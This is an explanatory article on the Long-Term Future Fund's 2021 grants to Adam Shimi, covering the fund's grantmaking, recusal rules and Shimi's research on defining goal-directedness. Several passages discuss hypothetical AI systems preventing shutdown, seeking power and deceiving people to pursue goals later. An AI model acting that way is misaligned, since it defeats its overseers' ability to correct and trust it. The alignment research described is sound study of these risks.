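# The Long-Term Future Fund's grants to Adam Shimi for independent AI alignment research, 2020–2021

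## The fund, the researcher and the research question

The Long-Term Future Fund (LTFF) made grants for work meant to reduce catastrophic risks, especially those from advanced artificial intelligence. It was part of Effective Altruism Funds (EA Funds), through which donors pool their money and let a small team choose the recipients. Most of those donors sympathise with effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good with limited money and time. In 2021 the LTFF made two grants totalling $77,355 to Adam Shimi, a computer scientist. He had moved in 2020 from the theory of distributed computing to AI alignment, the study of how to make AI systems act as the people who build and use them intend.

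Shimi was an independent researcher, meaning no university, laboratory or institute employed him to do this work. Independent researchers live on grants, savings or other jobs, and often have no supervisor. Many who work on alignment publish on the Alignment Forum, a website where researchers in the field post and discuss their work.

When the LTFF started in 2017, few other funders made grants in AI safety, as its outgoing managers recalled in *Closing the LTFF, Spending Down Funds, and a New AI Fund*. EA Funds launched a successor, the Transformative AI Fund, in August 2026, according to Giving What We Can's *Effective Altruism Funds* profile of the new fund. At the launch, EA Funds put the LTFF's lifetime total at more than 820 grants and just under $35 million. Shimi's two grants make up about 0.2% of that total.

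### Who ran the fund and who paid for it

In late 2020 five volunteers chose the grants: Matt Wage, Helen Toner, Oliver Habryka, Adam Gleave and Asya Bergal. They took questions from the public that December in the Long-Term Future Fund (2020) "Ask Us Anything" session on the Effective Altruism Forum. Gleave and Bergal were new. Gleave was a doctoral student in AI safety at Berkeley, and Bergal worked at AI Impacts, a nonprofit that studies how AI may develop. The fund had looked for people with their background, the team explained in the Long-Term Future Fund's *September 2020* (2020) payout report, because it expected more good applications in AI safety and wanted to judge them carefully. (A payout report is the fund's public account of a set of grants.)

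Wage left, and Bergal became chair in February 2021, as she recounts in *Reflections on my time on the Long-Term Future Fund* (2023). By the time of Shimi's first grant, the regular team had shrunk to Bergal, Gleave and Habryka. Three guest managers, Daniel Eth, Ozzie Gooen and Evan Hubinger, worked alongside them temporarily and under close supervision.

Nearly all of these people had other work. Bergal later estimated that fund managers usually spent three to ten hours a week on the fund. As a result, people active in AI safety judged applications from others in the same small field, so they often knew the work first-hand and sometimes knew the applicant. Hubinger, for example, was Shimi's collaborator and informal mentor.

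The fund had no endowment and relied on donors, who gave on a rolling basis. Gleave thought it should spend what it received, apart from a buffer to even out the rounds. In early December 2020 the fund had about $315,000 and had received roughly $1.2 million in donations so far that year. One manager guessed that it could use $2 million over the following year without lowering its standard.

That guess soon looked low. In the Long-Term Future Fund's *November 2020* (2020) payout report, the managers noted three times as many applications as in the previous round, and twice as many good ones. They put this down mostly to better outreach, particularly through the job board and newsletter of 80,000 Hours, a careers advice organisation. In the Long-Term Future Fund's *May 2021* (2021) payout report, they expected to spend $3–8 million in 2021, up from $1.4 million in 2020. The 27 grants in that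 report, worth $1,650,795, already exceeded total spending in 2020. Reaching the upper part of the range depended on money the fund had not yet raised. The managers had applied for $1–1.5 million from the Survival and Flourishing Fund, another funder of work on the long-term future, and hoped that other donors would give more.

Most of the grants went to individuals and small projects. Habryka explained why in the December session. Open Philanthropy, by far the largest funder in the area, very rarely made grants below about $300,000. Many private donors disliked giving to individuals, partly because such gifts were not tax-deductible. The Centre for Effective Altruism (CEA), the charity that then housed EA Funds, had set up a legal way to make deductible grants to people without charitable status, and the fund's managers knew many people, so they could collect references quickly. One call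 for applications, reposted in *Long Term Future Fund application is closing this Friday*, suggested that an individual might spend a few months on an open problem in AI alignment and write some blog posts about it.

### The path of an application

In 2020 the fund ran three rounds a year. Applicants filled in a form, which the team thought should take one to four hours for a project they had already thought through. Polishing it further was unlikely to help.

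The November 2020 report announced a public document on how the fund chose its grants. The fund first screened out about 40% of applications, which were outside its scope or clearly fell short. Each remaining application then went to one manager, who read it in detail, often interviewed the applicant, and might also read the applicant's earlier work or consult referees and outside experts. The manager then wrote a short assessment and proposed a score.

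Applicants from other disciplines were especially hard to assess because they had little alignment work to judge. Bergal told a physicist who asked about this that she did not expect newcomers to have a record in AI safety. For applicants with doctorates in other technical subjects, she checked whether their work was impressive by the standards of their own field and what their referees thought. She also considered whether the proposal made sense and how the person came across in conversation. She thought testing a capable person's fit for the field was worth funding in itself, because a success might lead to a whole career of research.

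The other managers then voted. Each gave a score from −5 to +5, where zero meant no impact, and the fund compared the average with a threshold of 2.5. A grant could therefore pass even if most managers scored it below the threshold. For example, scores of 5, 4, 2, 1 and 1 average 2.6. Supporters of the system valued this because it let an enthusiastic minority carry a grant that left the others lukewarm. Not every manager scored every application. In the spring 2021 round, one of the six managers gave no score to an application from the alignment researcher John Wentworth, and four of the others gave it the maximum.

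Managers recused themselves, or stood aside, when they had a connection to an applicant. In the September 2020 round, Gleave took no part in the discussion or vote on a grant to the Center for Human-Compatible AI, where he was a student, and Bergal did the same for AI Impacts, where she was a contractor. In a survey that year, some donors had asked how the fund dealt with conflicts of interest, and EA Funds was preparing stricter rules on grants to managers' personal acquaintances. Hubinger likewise stayed out of the vote and the final discussion on Shimi. Recusal protects the decision from partiality, but it can also remove useful information, since the person who leaves is often the one who knows the applicant's work best. It can also change the result. If the manager who gave the 5 in the example above withdraws, the mean of the remaining four scores falls to 2.0 and the application fails.

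By Bergal's later count, the fund received 211 applications in 2020 and made 34 grants, an acceptance rate of about 16%. Excluding the 40% of applications rejected at the first screening, the rate was a little over 25%, within the 15–30% that the team quoted for applications that were not obvious rejections.

CEA carried out the due diligence, and grantees had to submit progress reports on how they had spent the money. Closer scrutiny was rare because, as Gleave explained, many grants were too small to justify a detailed evaluation afterwards, though the managers did examine grantees' past work when they applied for renewal. The managers sometimes wrote down informally what would persuade them that a grant had been a good idea, but they did not regularly forecast results and check them later.

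Finally, the fund published a payout report with the names, the amounts and, for most grants, a manager's reasons. An applicant who did not want a public write-up could ask for a referral to a private donor, and the fund made a few grants anonymously. Grantees read their entries before publication, so the entries are probably somewhat tactful. The managers still printed their doubts, and Gleave's entry on Shimi contains several.

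### Shimi before the first grant

Shimi completed his PhD in 2020 at IRIT, a computer science research institute in Toulouse. He worked in distributed computing theory, the study of what a group of computers can achieve when they have to coordinate by exchanging messages and some of them may be slow or fail. Much of the work is writing definitions, because proving that a task is impossible under certain failures requires stating exactly what counts as a failure and what counts as completing the task. Gleave judged that Shimi had published at reasonable conferences, with one paper at PODC, which Gleave understood to be among the field's leading venues.

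From mid-2020 Shimi worked with Hubinger, a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that does mathematical and computer science research on alignment. Hubinger was the lead author of a 2019 paper on mesa-optimisation, the possibility that a system trained towards one objective ends up pursuing a different one. After his doctorate Shimi wrote several posts on the Alignment Forum as adamShimi, including a review of the literature on goal-directedness. He wanted a long-term job at an organisation, but the pandemic made one hard to find.

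The public record shows no LTFF funding for this early work. The fund issued three payout reports in 2020, beginning with the Long-Term Future Fund's *April 2020* (2020) report, and Shimi does not appear in any of them. The three totals, $488,350, $394,200 and $505,000, add up to $1,387,550. That matches the managers' figure of $1.4 million for the year, so a further round with other recipients is unlikely. The November list includes one anonymous grant, of up to $40,000, but it went to a PhD student with a strong record in technical AI research, a description that does not fit Shimi, a newcomer from distributed computing.

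### Deconfusion and goal-directedness

Much of what Shimi wanted to do is called deconfusion, which is research that tries to make a vague but important concept clear enough to reason with. The result may be a formal definition or something more modest, such as a list of the different things people have meant by the same word.

His first target was goal-directedness, the property of acting in pursuit of a goal. A thermostat switches the heating on when the room cools and off when it warms. It could be described as pursuing a temperature, but it has only one response, and it keeps sending the same signal if the boiler breaks. A chess program compares thousands of continuations and finds another route to checkmate when its opponent blocks one. Most people would call the chess program more goal-directed. They would find it harder to say what the difference is, whether it comes in degrees, and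 whether to look for it in the behaviour or in the mechanism that produces it, and researchers also disagree on these points.

The question matters because many arguments for expecting danger from advanced AI assume that such systems will pursue goals. A system with a goal has reason to gather resources and to prevent people from switching it off, since both help with almost any goal. If a future system is not goal-directed in the relevant sense, these arguments do not apply to it. Until that sense is clear, nobody can tell which systems the arguments cover or what to measure to find out.

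Economists and decision theorists represent an agent as maximising a utility function, a rule that assigns a number to each outcome according to how much the agent prefers it. This is too broad to define having a goal, because any system, even a stone, maximises the function that assigns 1 to its exact history and 0 to every other. A useful definition needs a further condition, for instance that the goal be simple, or that an observer who knows it can predict what the system will do in new circumstances.

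Gleave saw a practical need for such work. He wrote in the Long-Term Future Fund's report on Shimi's grant that slippery language was common in AI safety and often led researchers to misunderstand one another. Richard Ngo, to whom the fund had granted up to $150,000 for a PhD in November 2020, shared that complaint but did not want more formalism. In a passage of his application that the fund printed in its report for that month, he argued that most current beliefs about future AI, including the belief that it will pursue large-scale goals, rest on loose analogies with humans. He noted that critics, including himself, had faulted early arguments for applying formalisms like utility maximisation where they did not belong. He proposed to draw on cognitive science and evolution instead, and to accept less precise concepts if they predicted behaviour better. Shimi, who had trained as a theorist,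 planned to look for a formal definition.

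## The two grants: amounts, reasons and doubts

Shimi's first grant was $60,000 for a year of independent research in AI alignment, to help him move into the field from theoretical computer science. The Long-Term Future Fund listed it in its May 2021 report, with a payout date of 2 April 2021. The grant was close to the round's mean of about $61,000 and above the median of $42,000, and it made up about 3.6% of the $1,650,795 total. Gleave explained the decision in roughly 500 words.

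### Gleave's case for the first grant

Gleave particularly liked Shimi's literature review on goal-directedness, which he found an excellent introduction with a useful taxonomy of the motivations for studying the subject. He called it a good example of research distillation, which means explaining and organising existing research so that others can use it. He thought neither academia nor the major corporate AI labs gave people enough reason to do this. A good summary can save many readers a week each, but young academics usually need new results to get a job. Gleave was not sure that AI safety needed much distillation yet, because the field was still fairly small. He thought it would probably benefit from a little more, and that the need would grow with the field.

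Shimi also planned to formalise goal-directedness. Gleave thought him well prepared for this because he had trained in theory and the review showed that he understood the existing work. Gleave doubted that anyone would find a formalism that everybody accepted, but he considered the attempts useful because they expose hidden assumptions. He expected them to lead eventually to a more precise account of the different kinds of goal-directedness.

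To see how a failed definition can help, suppose someone proposes that a system is goal-directed if it reaches the same end state from many starting points. A marble in a bowl meets this definition, since it always comes to rest at the bottom. Anyone who objects has to say what the marble lacks, perhaps the ability to compare several courses of action, and others can then argue about that requirement. Gleave's view also made the grant harder to judge afterwards, because Shimi could miss his stated target and still produce what Gleave hoped for.

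Gleave then turned to the way Shimi would be working. He set a fairly high bar for long-term independent research because he thought it hard to be productive in isolation. Three facts made him more positive about Shimi:

- His doctorate had given him significant research experience, so he was more likely to make progress with limited oversight.
- Hubinger was spending about an hour a week on informal mentoring, which Gleave thought would provide some accountability and an independent perspective.
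- Shimi was looking for a long-term job, and the pandemic was holding up his search.

Gleave concluded that it was reasonable to support Shimi for a year while he looked for a job. The job search matters because Gleave was sceptical about long periods of working alone, and the search meant the grant would cover the time between a doctorate and a job. The mentoring was fairly limited. An hour a week is about 50 hours a year, or 2.5% of a full-time working year, and it depended on the goodwill of one busy person.

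Gleave's main concern was Shimi's record. Shimi's papers on distributed computing had only six citations when Gleave wrote, which suggested to him that they had made little difference to their field. Shimi might be better suited to AI safety, but he had worked on it too briefly for Gleave to be confident. In Shimi's favor, Gleave noted that he had published at good conferences. Gleave did not know distributed computing well enough to judge the papers themselves, so he relied mainly on his impressions of Shimi's recent writing on AI.

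Six citations are weak evidence about someone who had finished his doctorate only the year before, since papers are often not cited much for years. The case for the grant therefore depended mostly on a few months of posts, which Gleave could at least read and judge for himself. He gave no probability that the grant would succeed, although he estimated a 25% chance that he would regret a grant to a PhD student in the same round.

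### The top-up

The *December 2021* report by Bergal, Habryka and colleagues covers the grants that the fund paid between August and December of that year, including $17,355 for Shimi as "slack money for increased productivity in AI Alignment research". Slack money eases a tight budget without paying for a particular project. The PhD student in the spring round, for example, planned to spend a similar supplement on home office equipment, meal replacements and a cleaning service. The fund did not publish what Shimi would spend his on.

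Hubinger wrote the 67-word rationale for the top-up. Shimi had been doing independent research under the earlier grant, had found money tight, and thought more would make him more productive. The fund was still excited about his research, and Hubinger considered the top-up "a very robustly good grant".

His entry on another grant in the same report helps to explain this confidence. He argued there that many people doing good work on AI safety spend too little on their own productivity, and that the fund does well to correct this. Gleave had made a related argument in the spring. He would rather have ten researchers who each produce 1.1 units of research than eleven who each produce one. The total is the same, but a smaller group spends less time on communication, and a higher average standard helps the field's reputation and affects who joins it. On this reasoning, a top-up for a researcher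 the fund already rates well can be a better use of money than a grant to an additional person. But this depends on the extra money producing more research, and Hubinger cited only Shimi's own opinion that it would.

Gleave's entry is more than seven times as long as Hubinger's. Bergal, the fund's chair, explained that write-ups were shorter than before because the fund was making more grants and its managers had little time. The report covers 34 grantees in about five months, as many grants as the fund had made in all of 2020. She expected to write a single sentence about most grants in future, and more about those that were large or especially interesting. Hubinger wrote more about two grants of $250,000 or more, and included his reservations about them. His short entry on Shimi is therefore poor evidence of how carefully the fund considered the top-up.

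Gleave had worried about Shimi's short record in AI safety. The fund must have learned something about that from several more months of his work, but Hubinger did not name any of the research he found exciting. He also did not mention the job search, which had been one reason for paying Shimi for a year.

Bergal and colleagues reported that the fund accepted 54% of the applications that passed the first screening, well above the 15–30% the team had earlier quoted for such applications. This could reflect a lower standard or better applications, and a repeat grantee like Shimi was in any case easier to assess than a newcomer. In *July 2021*, Bergal, Habryka and colleagues also announced that the fund had replaced its fixed rounds with applications at any time, so a grantee who ran short of money mid-year no longer had to wait for the next deadline.

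### Hubinger's part in the two decisions

Hubinger recused himself from the decision on the $60,000 grant because Shimi had applied to spend the year collaborating with him. Such recusals were common in a small field. At least one manager stood aside on five of the 27 grants that the Long-Term Future Fund reported that spring. Recused managers could still supply facts. For example, Gleave did not vote on the grant to the Center for Human-Compatible AI, but the other managers asked him beforehand about the work of the engineers it would pay. No public record shows whether they also asked Hubinger about Shimi.

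Some months later Hubinger evaluated Shimi's top-up. His position at the fund had probably changed by then. *EA Funds has appointed new fund managers* (Jonas_ and SamDeere, 2021) lists him as a guest manager for March and April 2021. The July report still included him among its authors, while the only new guest manager was Luisa Rodriguez. Bergal recalled in *Reflections on my time on the Long-Term Future Fund* that Hubinger became a permanent manager, but she gave no date. The entry on the top-up has no recusal note and does not explain why he could evaluate this grant after standing aside from the earlier one.

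The fund had published a draft *LTFF Conflict of Interest Policy* in February 2020. The draft required managers who had collaborated with an applicant on a significant project to tell their colleagues, but not to recuse themselves. A project counted as significant if it had at least $10,000 at stake or took more than 50 hours. Joint research on a $60,000 grant would presumably qualify, so the draft would have let Hubinger vote on both grants if he disclosed the connection.

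Readers of the draft disagreed about whether an active collaboration should require recusal. One thought it fairly obvious that it should. A fund manager replied that usually only one or two people on the team knew enough about a project to assess it, and that the whole team could spend no more than an hour together on any one grant. If the best-informed person withdrew, the others would either have to take that person's word, and so vote mostly on their trust in a colleague, or miss good grants. Another reader thought little would be lost, because the remaining managers could still approve the grant and would have to look into it more closely themselves. Shimi's first grant supports this last point, because Gleave also worked on AI safety and could assess Shimi's posts without relying on Hubinger's vote.

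EA Funds had stricter internal rules. Jonas Vollmer, who ran EA Funds and posted as Jonas_, told a reader on 30 March 2021 that the policy was not yet public. In January 2022 he posted the working version in the comments under his and SamDeere's announcement. Under this policy, a close work relationship was a potential conflict of interest, which the manager had to disclose to the fund's chair. By default the manager then stayed out of the discussion and the vote and gave up access to the evaluation document, though colleagues could still ask for the manager's opinion, as they would ask a referee. If nobody else could evaluate the application well, the fund could pass it to another grantmaker. If that wasn't possible, the fund could let the conflicted manager evaluate the application after the chair and the head of EA Funds had discussed the case. Managers did not have to mention conflicts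 or recusals in payout reports.

Hubinger's recusal in the spring fits these rules, and his evaluation of the top-up may fit them too. He and Shimi may no longer have worked closely together, the chair may have approved his involvement, or another manager may have made the decision and left him to write it up. The rules did not require a note, so its absence does not count against any of these explanations. Nothing published suggests misconduct, but donors could not know who else had checked the decision.

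### What an hour of research cost

Neither Gleave nor Hubinger explained how the fund arrived at the amounts. Assuming 2,000 hours of work a year (40 hours a week for 50 weeks), the $60,000 grant came to $30 an hour. The two grants together came to about $39 an hour if they covered the same year. By then, the fund's own managers could choose to receive $40 an hour as contractors, as Bergal mentioned under the announcement by Jonas_ and SamDeere.

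In the Long-Term Future Fund's spring report, Gleave wrote that he would be very excited to pay $50 for one more hour of work by a median junior researcher in the field. He would be slightly in favour at $100 and was inclined to say no at $200, though he was unsure. Both of Shimi's rates are below $50, so he was cheap by this standard.

However, Gleave added that he could easily go four times higher or lower depending on the candidate. At the bottom of that range, the three prices fall to $12.50, $25 and $50, and $30 an hour is no longer an obvious bargain. Whether the grant was good value therefore depended mainly on how good a researcher Shimi was, which was what Gleave felt least sure about.

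Gleave was also writing about a different kind of grant, a supplement for PhD students who already had a stipend. He guessed that $20,000 a year would buy 2 to 8 extra hours of productive work a week, or about $50 to $200 per extra hour. Shimi's first grant paid for his whole working year, including any time he would have spent on alignment without it. If he would have done 800 hours anyway, the $60,000 bought only 1,200 more, at $50 each.

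The benchmark suits the top-up better, because Shimi wanted that money to get more out of work he was already doing. The table shows how many extra productive hours $17,355 would have had to buy at each of Gleave's prices.

| Price per extra hour | Gleave's attitude for a median junior researcher | Extra hours needed | Extra hours a week over 50 weeks |
|---|---|---|---|
| $50 | Very excited | 347 | 6.9 |
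| $100 | Weakly in favour | 174 | 3.5 |
| $200 | Leaning against, but uncertain | 87 | 1.7 |

Seven extra hours a week is near the top of the range that Gleave expected from a slightly larger sum, and three and a half is well within it. But the fund did not state what period the top-up covered. If it was six months, the weekly figures double, and Shimi would have needed about 14 extra productive hours a week to bring the price down to $50 an hour.

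## The research before and during the grants

Shimi published most of his work on goal-directedness before his first LTFF grant. LessWrong, a forum that shares many posts with the Alignment Forum, has an index on the subject titled *Goal-Directedness*. It lists ten posts under Shimi's name alone, seven from before the grant and three from one week in August 2021. The literature review that Gleave praised, which Shimi wrote with two collaborators, also came before the grant.

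### Trying and succeeding: the posts of June 2020

On 3 June 2020, Shimi proposed a measure of how hard a system tries to reach a goal, which he called focus (adamShimi, *Focus*, 2020). He started from the philosopher Daniel Dennett's intentional stance, which means treating a system as if it had beliefs and desires and predicting that it will act sensibly on them. On this view, a system has a goal if such predictions work well. Shimi disagreed with people who also require a goal-directed system to usually reach its goal. For example, the Go program AlphaGo is still playing to win even though it consistently loses to its stronger successor, AlphaZero.

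The calculation needs the system's policy (the rule that determines its action in each state) and a goal G (a set of states).

1. Assign a reward of 1 to every state in G and 0 to every other state.
2. Collect all the policies that reinforcement learning (training by trial, error and reward) can produce with this reward. Policies from the middle of training count too, so the set contains weak players as well as strong ones.
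3. Measure the distance between the system's policy and this set, for instance by counting the states in which the system acts differently from the closest policy in the set.
4. The focus of the system on G is inversely proportional to that distance.

Michele Campolo, one of Shimi's collaborators, tried the definition on a corridor of numbered states, in each of which an agent can either move forward or return to state 1. One agent has learned to reach state 4 and another to reach state 5. They act differently only in state 4, where the first agent returns to state 1 so it can collect its reward again and the second moves on. In a corridor of 1,000 states they agree in 999, so the first agent has almost perfect focus on state 5 even though it never gets there. Campolo thought this might just mean that the two goals are similar, and Shimi replied that perhaps behaviour cannot distinguish them.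 But the result depends on counting all states equally. If the distance covered only the four states that the first agent visits, the two agents would differ in one of the four, however long the corridor.

Shimi had already noticed other problems. If training can start from any policy and last for no time, every policy belongs to the set and every system has perfect focus on every goal. He suggested requiring enough training to update the value of each state at least once. Joe Collman, another collaborator, pointed out that a program that had visited every position in Go would be extremely capable, so this requirement would bring competence back into the definition of focus. Broad goals were also too easy to score well on. A system that fetches bananas scores at least as well on "fetch bananas or win at chess" as on "fetch bananas", so Shimi wanted to give broad goals less weight.

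Rohin Shah, whose posts of 2018 and 2019 had prompted much of this discussion, agreed that a goal-directed system could be bad at reaching its goal, but objected that the definition left out generalisation, the ability to pursue a goal in unfamiliar circumstances. Shimi had mentioned SARSA, a learning algorithm that in its simplest form keeps a table of values. An experience in one state changes only that state's entry, so the algorithm learns nothing about states it has not visited. Letting it visit every state causes a different problem, which Shah illustrated with the example of someone who wants sweet food and tries an unfamiliar fruit that turns out to be bitter. A fully trained policy would avoid the fruit, so under the definition this sensible experiment would count as a lack of focus.

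Shimi accepted the example, though he thought a system that rarely made such mistakes could still score well. He began to doubt that reinforcement learning was the right basis, but still expected to find a way to measure effort separately from competence. Tan Zhi-Xuan, who commented on *Focus*, had been working with colleagues on something similar, a program that infers an agent's goal from its actions even when the agent fails. The program models how well the agent searches for a plan separately from how much it searches, and it outperformed an established method of inferring goals. The work supports Shimi's intuition more than his definition, because the program does not compare whole policies.

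On 8 June 2020, five days after proposing focus, Shimi argued that goal-directedness depends only on behaviour. He held that two systems that would act identically in every environment are equally goal-directed, even if one makes plans and the other looks up its actions in an enormous table. Looking inside a system could help people predict its behaviour, he thought, but the definition should not refer to what they find there. He reasoned that people care about goal-directedness because it helps predict a system's safety and usefulness, and that both depend only on behaviour.

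Richard Ngo answered that knowing whether someone is angry helps to predict violence, yet anger is most naturally understood as an internal state, and people can fake anger. John Wentworth argued that even if safety depends only on behaviour, goal-directedness may be one of the causes of behaviour, so it need not be defined behaviourally. Shimi conceded that his argument probably failed but kept its conclusion.

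### The literature review of January 2021

Shimi began a more systematic series on 9 November 2020 with *Why You Should Care About Goal-Directedness*. The literature review followed on 18 January 2021. In it, Shimi, Campolo and Collman collected other writers' ideas about what goal-directedness involves and turned each recurring idea into a test for proposed definitions. They did not endorse every idea, but thought that anyone who rejected one should have good reasons.

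The review begins with what counts as a goal. A common argument was that a superintelligent AI would act as if it maximised expected utility, because people could exploit it if its preferences were inconsistent. Shah had replied that this implies very little about the AI's behaviour, because some utility function fits any behaviour at all, even a stone's. Such a function can't be used for prediction, because writing it down requires already knowing what the system will do. The review's test therefore excludes any definition that accepts all utility functions as goals. A definition could accept only simple functions or, as Ngo proposed, describe goals in terms of the system's own concepts.

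The next test is whether describing a system by its goal predicts its behaviour better than describing its mechanism, as it increasingly should when the system becomes more goal-directed. The physicist Max Tegmark gives the example of a football match, where Newton's laws most easily explain the ball's flight and the wish to score most easily explains the player's kick. Laurent Orseau and colleagues had made such comparisons in small simulated worlds. Their method classed an object running in circles as a device and one heading straight for a particular zone as an agent.

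Shah read a draft and thought this a reasonable account of what people mean by goals, but doubted that it could reveal much about the risk from AI. Shimi and his co-authors replied that human intuitions are better suited to systems that people can explain by their goals, so scenarios in which such systems are dangerous deserve more confidence. They added that systems harder to explain could also be dangerous. Their reply is only a partial answer, because it supports trusting predictions about explainable systems without giving a reason to think those systems are more likely to do harm.

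The authors drew on psychology to discuss generalisation, since psychologists have long distinguished goals from habits. Habits are quick and take little effort but fail when circumstances change, whereas goal-directed behaviour takes more thought and adapts. A more goal-directed system should therefore cope better with changes in its environment.

One of the five tests, far-sightedness, says that the more goal-directed a system is, the longer-term the effects it considers. The authors found this idea almost only in writing about alignment. Psychologists and Dennett would call a system goal-directed even if it cared only about the next minute. Alignment researchers probably based the requirement on arguments about risk rather than on the ordinary idea of a goal, since their main worries, such as an AI that deceives people now to get its way later, involve looking ahead.

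The last test, on competence, built on the idea behind focus. The authors separated a system's ability to reach a goal at all from how efficiently it moves towards it. They required only a minimal ability to reach the goal, since nobody can recognise the goal of a completely incompetent system, but they expected efficiency to rise with goal-directedness. They mentioned a possible counterexample, the quantilizer, which picks at random from the best few per cent of actions instead of always taking the best one. It gives up some efficiency to avoid extreme side effects, and may still reach its goal.

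Shimi and his co-authors then applied the tests to four proposals.

| Proposal | A system is goal-directed if | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Dennett's intentional stance | treating it as having beliefs and desires predicts it better than a mechanical description | "Better" has no precise meaning |
| A utility version of the stance, from a forum comment | maximising a utility function is the most efficient description of it | How to measure the simplicity of the function is an open question |
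| Ngo's criteria | it plans, compares outcomes, considers large scales, acts coherently, adapts and knows it is part of the world | They describe how goal-directedness arises more than what the system will do |
| Vanessa Kosoy's definition | any policy that does as well must be much more complex than the goal | It is hard to interpret and does not cover long-term effects |

Only Kosoy's proposal was completely formal. A policy has goal-directed intelligence of at least g if, for some utility function U and some prior ζ (a set of initial beliefs about the world), every policy π′ that does at least as well satisfies

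K(π′) ≥ D(ζ₀‖ζ) + K(U) + g.

Here K is the length of the shortest program that describes something, and D measures how far the prior is from a standard one, ζ₀. Matching the system takes a program at least g bits longer than a description of its goal. If two policies have the same goal, the one with the higher score gets better results. But the formula sets only a minimum complexity, so a policy can score highly and still be hard to explain. The authors considered this definition and the utility version of Dennett's stance the most promising.

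Daniel Kokotajlo, another alignment researcher, disagreed with the method. He wanted to look for a definition that makes the standard arguments about AI risk work, and to reject the arguments if no such definition exists. Shimi thought it would be extremely hard to prove that none exists. He preferred to formalise what people seemed to mean and then see whether the arguments held.

He defended this choice in a separate post the next day, 19 January 2021. He had tried starting from the arguments, for example the claim that an AI would improve itself because doing so helps it reach its goal. Each time he found that the argument relied on the system trying to get better at reaching its goal, which was the idea he wanted to define. Ngo replied that complex concepts such as democracy have no fundamental definition either, and that researchers should choose the features that are useful for their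 purpose.

### A formal attempt three weeks before the grant

Shimi's most detailed attempt at a formal account dates from 11 March 2021. In Shimi's *Behavioral Sufficient Statistics for Goal-Directedness* (2021), he imagined knowing everything a system would do in a finite set of environments. He excluded goals more complex than the system itself, which blocks the trick of writing its whole behaviour into the goal. For each remaining goal he calculated four quantities:

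- the complexity of the goal;
- how often the system reaches it across environments and starting points, with a deduction for goals that random actions would reach easily;
- how quickly the system reaches it compared with the best possible policy;
- how closely the system's actions match those that a reasonably well-trained policy for that goal would favour.

He also included a measure of how well a simple mechanical model predicts the system. The list covers four of the review's five topics, omitting far-sightedness. Shimi acknowledged that nobody could calculate these numbers for a real system, but he hoped they would give researchers common ground.

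A reader whom Shimi called John, presumably Wentworth, objected first to the title's reference to sufficient statistics. A sufficient statistic retains all the information in the data that bears on some question, and Shimi had not ruled out that other information about a system could matter. John then criticised the formulas. One of them measures error as the difference in value between the best action and the chosen action, divided by the value of the best action. If those values are 10 and 8, the error is 0.2. Adding 90 to both does not change the system's preferences, but it reduces the error to 0.02. John concluded that Shimi had found proxies for his concepts, and that proxies fail when someone optimises for them.

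Shimi agreed after a private conversation and said he was now trying to argue for each property so precisely that only one formula would fit. So he knew before the grant began that writing a formula was much easier than showing it was the right one.

### Two corrections in August 2021

On 8 August 2021, four months into the grant, Shimi withdrew his argument against starting from the uses of the concept of goal-directedness, and credited Wentworth with pushing him to do so. In *Applications for Deconfusing Goal-Directedness* (2021), he admitted that he had gone off on tangents without any way to check their relevance, and had overlooked useful lines of research. He now derived requirements from four applications of the concept.

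Two of Shimi's criteria limit how narrow or broad the definition of goal-directedness can be. Many arguments about AI risk concern convergent subgoals, such as staying switched on and acquiring resources. Shimi wanted every system with such subgoals to count as highly goal-directed, so the definition must be broad enough to include them all. He also wanted the warnings in Hubinger's paper on mesa-optimisation to apply to every goal-directed system, so the definition must not be too broad. Those warnings concerned systems that search internally for the best option, but Shimi expected some dangerous systems to work differently.

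The third application was to replace optimal policies in arguments about advanced AI. Theorists often assume that an AI will act perfectly, although even AlphaGo does not. A problem that affects only perfect systems may never matter, but one that also affects merely competent systems could occur before anyone is looking for it. Shimi therefore wanted a definition that covers an average chess player, which led him back to the idea behind focus. Finally, he wanted the definition to rate systems that act as their overseer would approve as less goal-directed than pure maximisers. He shared this intuition with Shah and others but could not yet justify it.

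The next day Shimi corrected his behavioural account of June 2020. In *Goal-Directedness and Behavior, Redux* (2021), he wrote that he might have seemed to reject all talk of beliefs and desires, or all use of knowledge about a system's insides, though he held neither view. He still thought people care about goal-directedness because of the behaviour it leads to, but he now gave more weight to what a system might believe as a result of its training data and learning algorithm. This was a smaller change than the previous day's, since he had already said in 2020 that checking a system would probably require looking inside it.

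One reader asked about deception, since a goal-directed system could temporarily imitate almost any behaviour. Shimi answered that such a system would eventually have to pursue its goal to achieve it, but he was not sure people could detect the deception. His answer works for a definition based on everything a system will ever do, but it is less useful to someone testing a system before release, who sees only its early behaviour.

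Shimi also said the main uncertainty in his project was whether anyone could formalise the behaviour of goal-directed systems at all. He had seen no convincing argument that it was impossible and was confident of some progress. His last post in the index, on 13 August 2021, reviews the paper by Orseau and colleagues. He apparently did not finish the formalisation he had planned. When a reader later asked for a retrospective on the project, Shimi said he could probably write one after some rereading.

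### How alignment research gains knowledge

By then Shimi was also interested in the broader question of how researchers can learn anything reliable about AI systems that do not yet exist. In March 2021, before the grant, he had proposed sorting alignment research by which part of the task "make AIs well-behaved" it addresses. Some researchers clarify which AIs people will build, others clarify what "well-behaved" means, and others look for solutions based on answers to both questions. He opposed settling on one shared framework too early, because the field might solve the wrong problem or spend decades on theory. Kokotajlo liked the scheme but found the discussion too abstract, and asked what anyone should do differently as a result. Shimi planned to test the scheme by using it to review forum posts with Collman and Jérémy Perret.

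He returned to the subject during the grant, in October 2021, in the first essay of his series *Epistemic Cookbook for Alignment*. He compared alignment to curing a disease that has not yet appeared. Researchers can experiment on similar problems but not on the disease itself, so they need other ways to gain knowledge. Shimi took three such ways from theoretical computer science, his old field.

The simplex algorithm solves a common type of optimisation problem quickly in practice, but it is extremely slow on certain inputs. Daniel Spielman and Shang-Hua Teng explained its practical speed by showing that the slow inputs are so rare that a small random change usually turns them into easy ones. Shimi saw the same pattern in work by Alex Turner and colleagues on convergent subgoals. Some goals give an AI no reason to seek power, but in some settings they are rare, and small changes to them give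 the AI a reason to seek power again. This reasoning has a weak point, because people do not choose goals at random, and safe goals might be more common among those they do choose.

Computer scientists also show that a problem is hard by proving that an easier version is already hard. Shimi applied this to Goodhart's law, the tendency of a measure to stop tracking what people want once they optimise for it. Critics object that human values change, so there are no fixed values for a measure to stop tracking. Shimi answered that changing values are presumably harder to track than fixed ones, so if fixed values are hard to track, changing ones are too. To maintain their objection, critics would have to show that changing values are easier to track.

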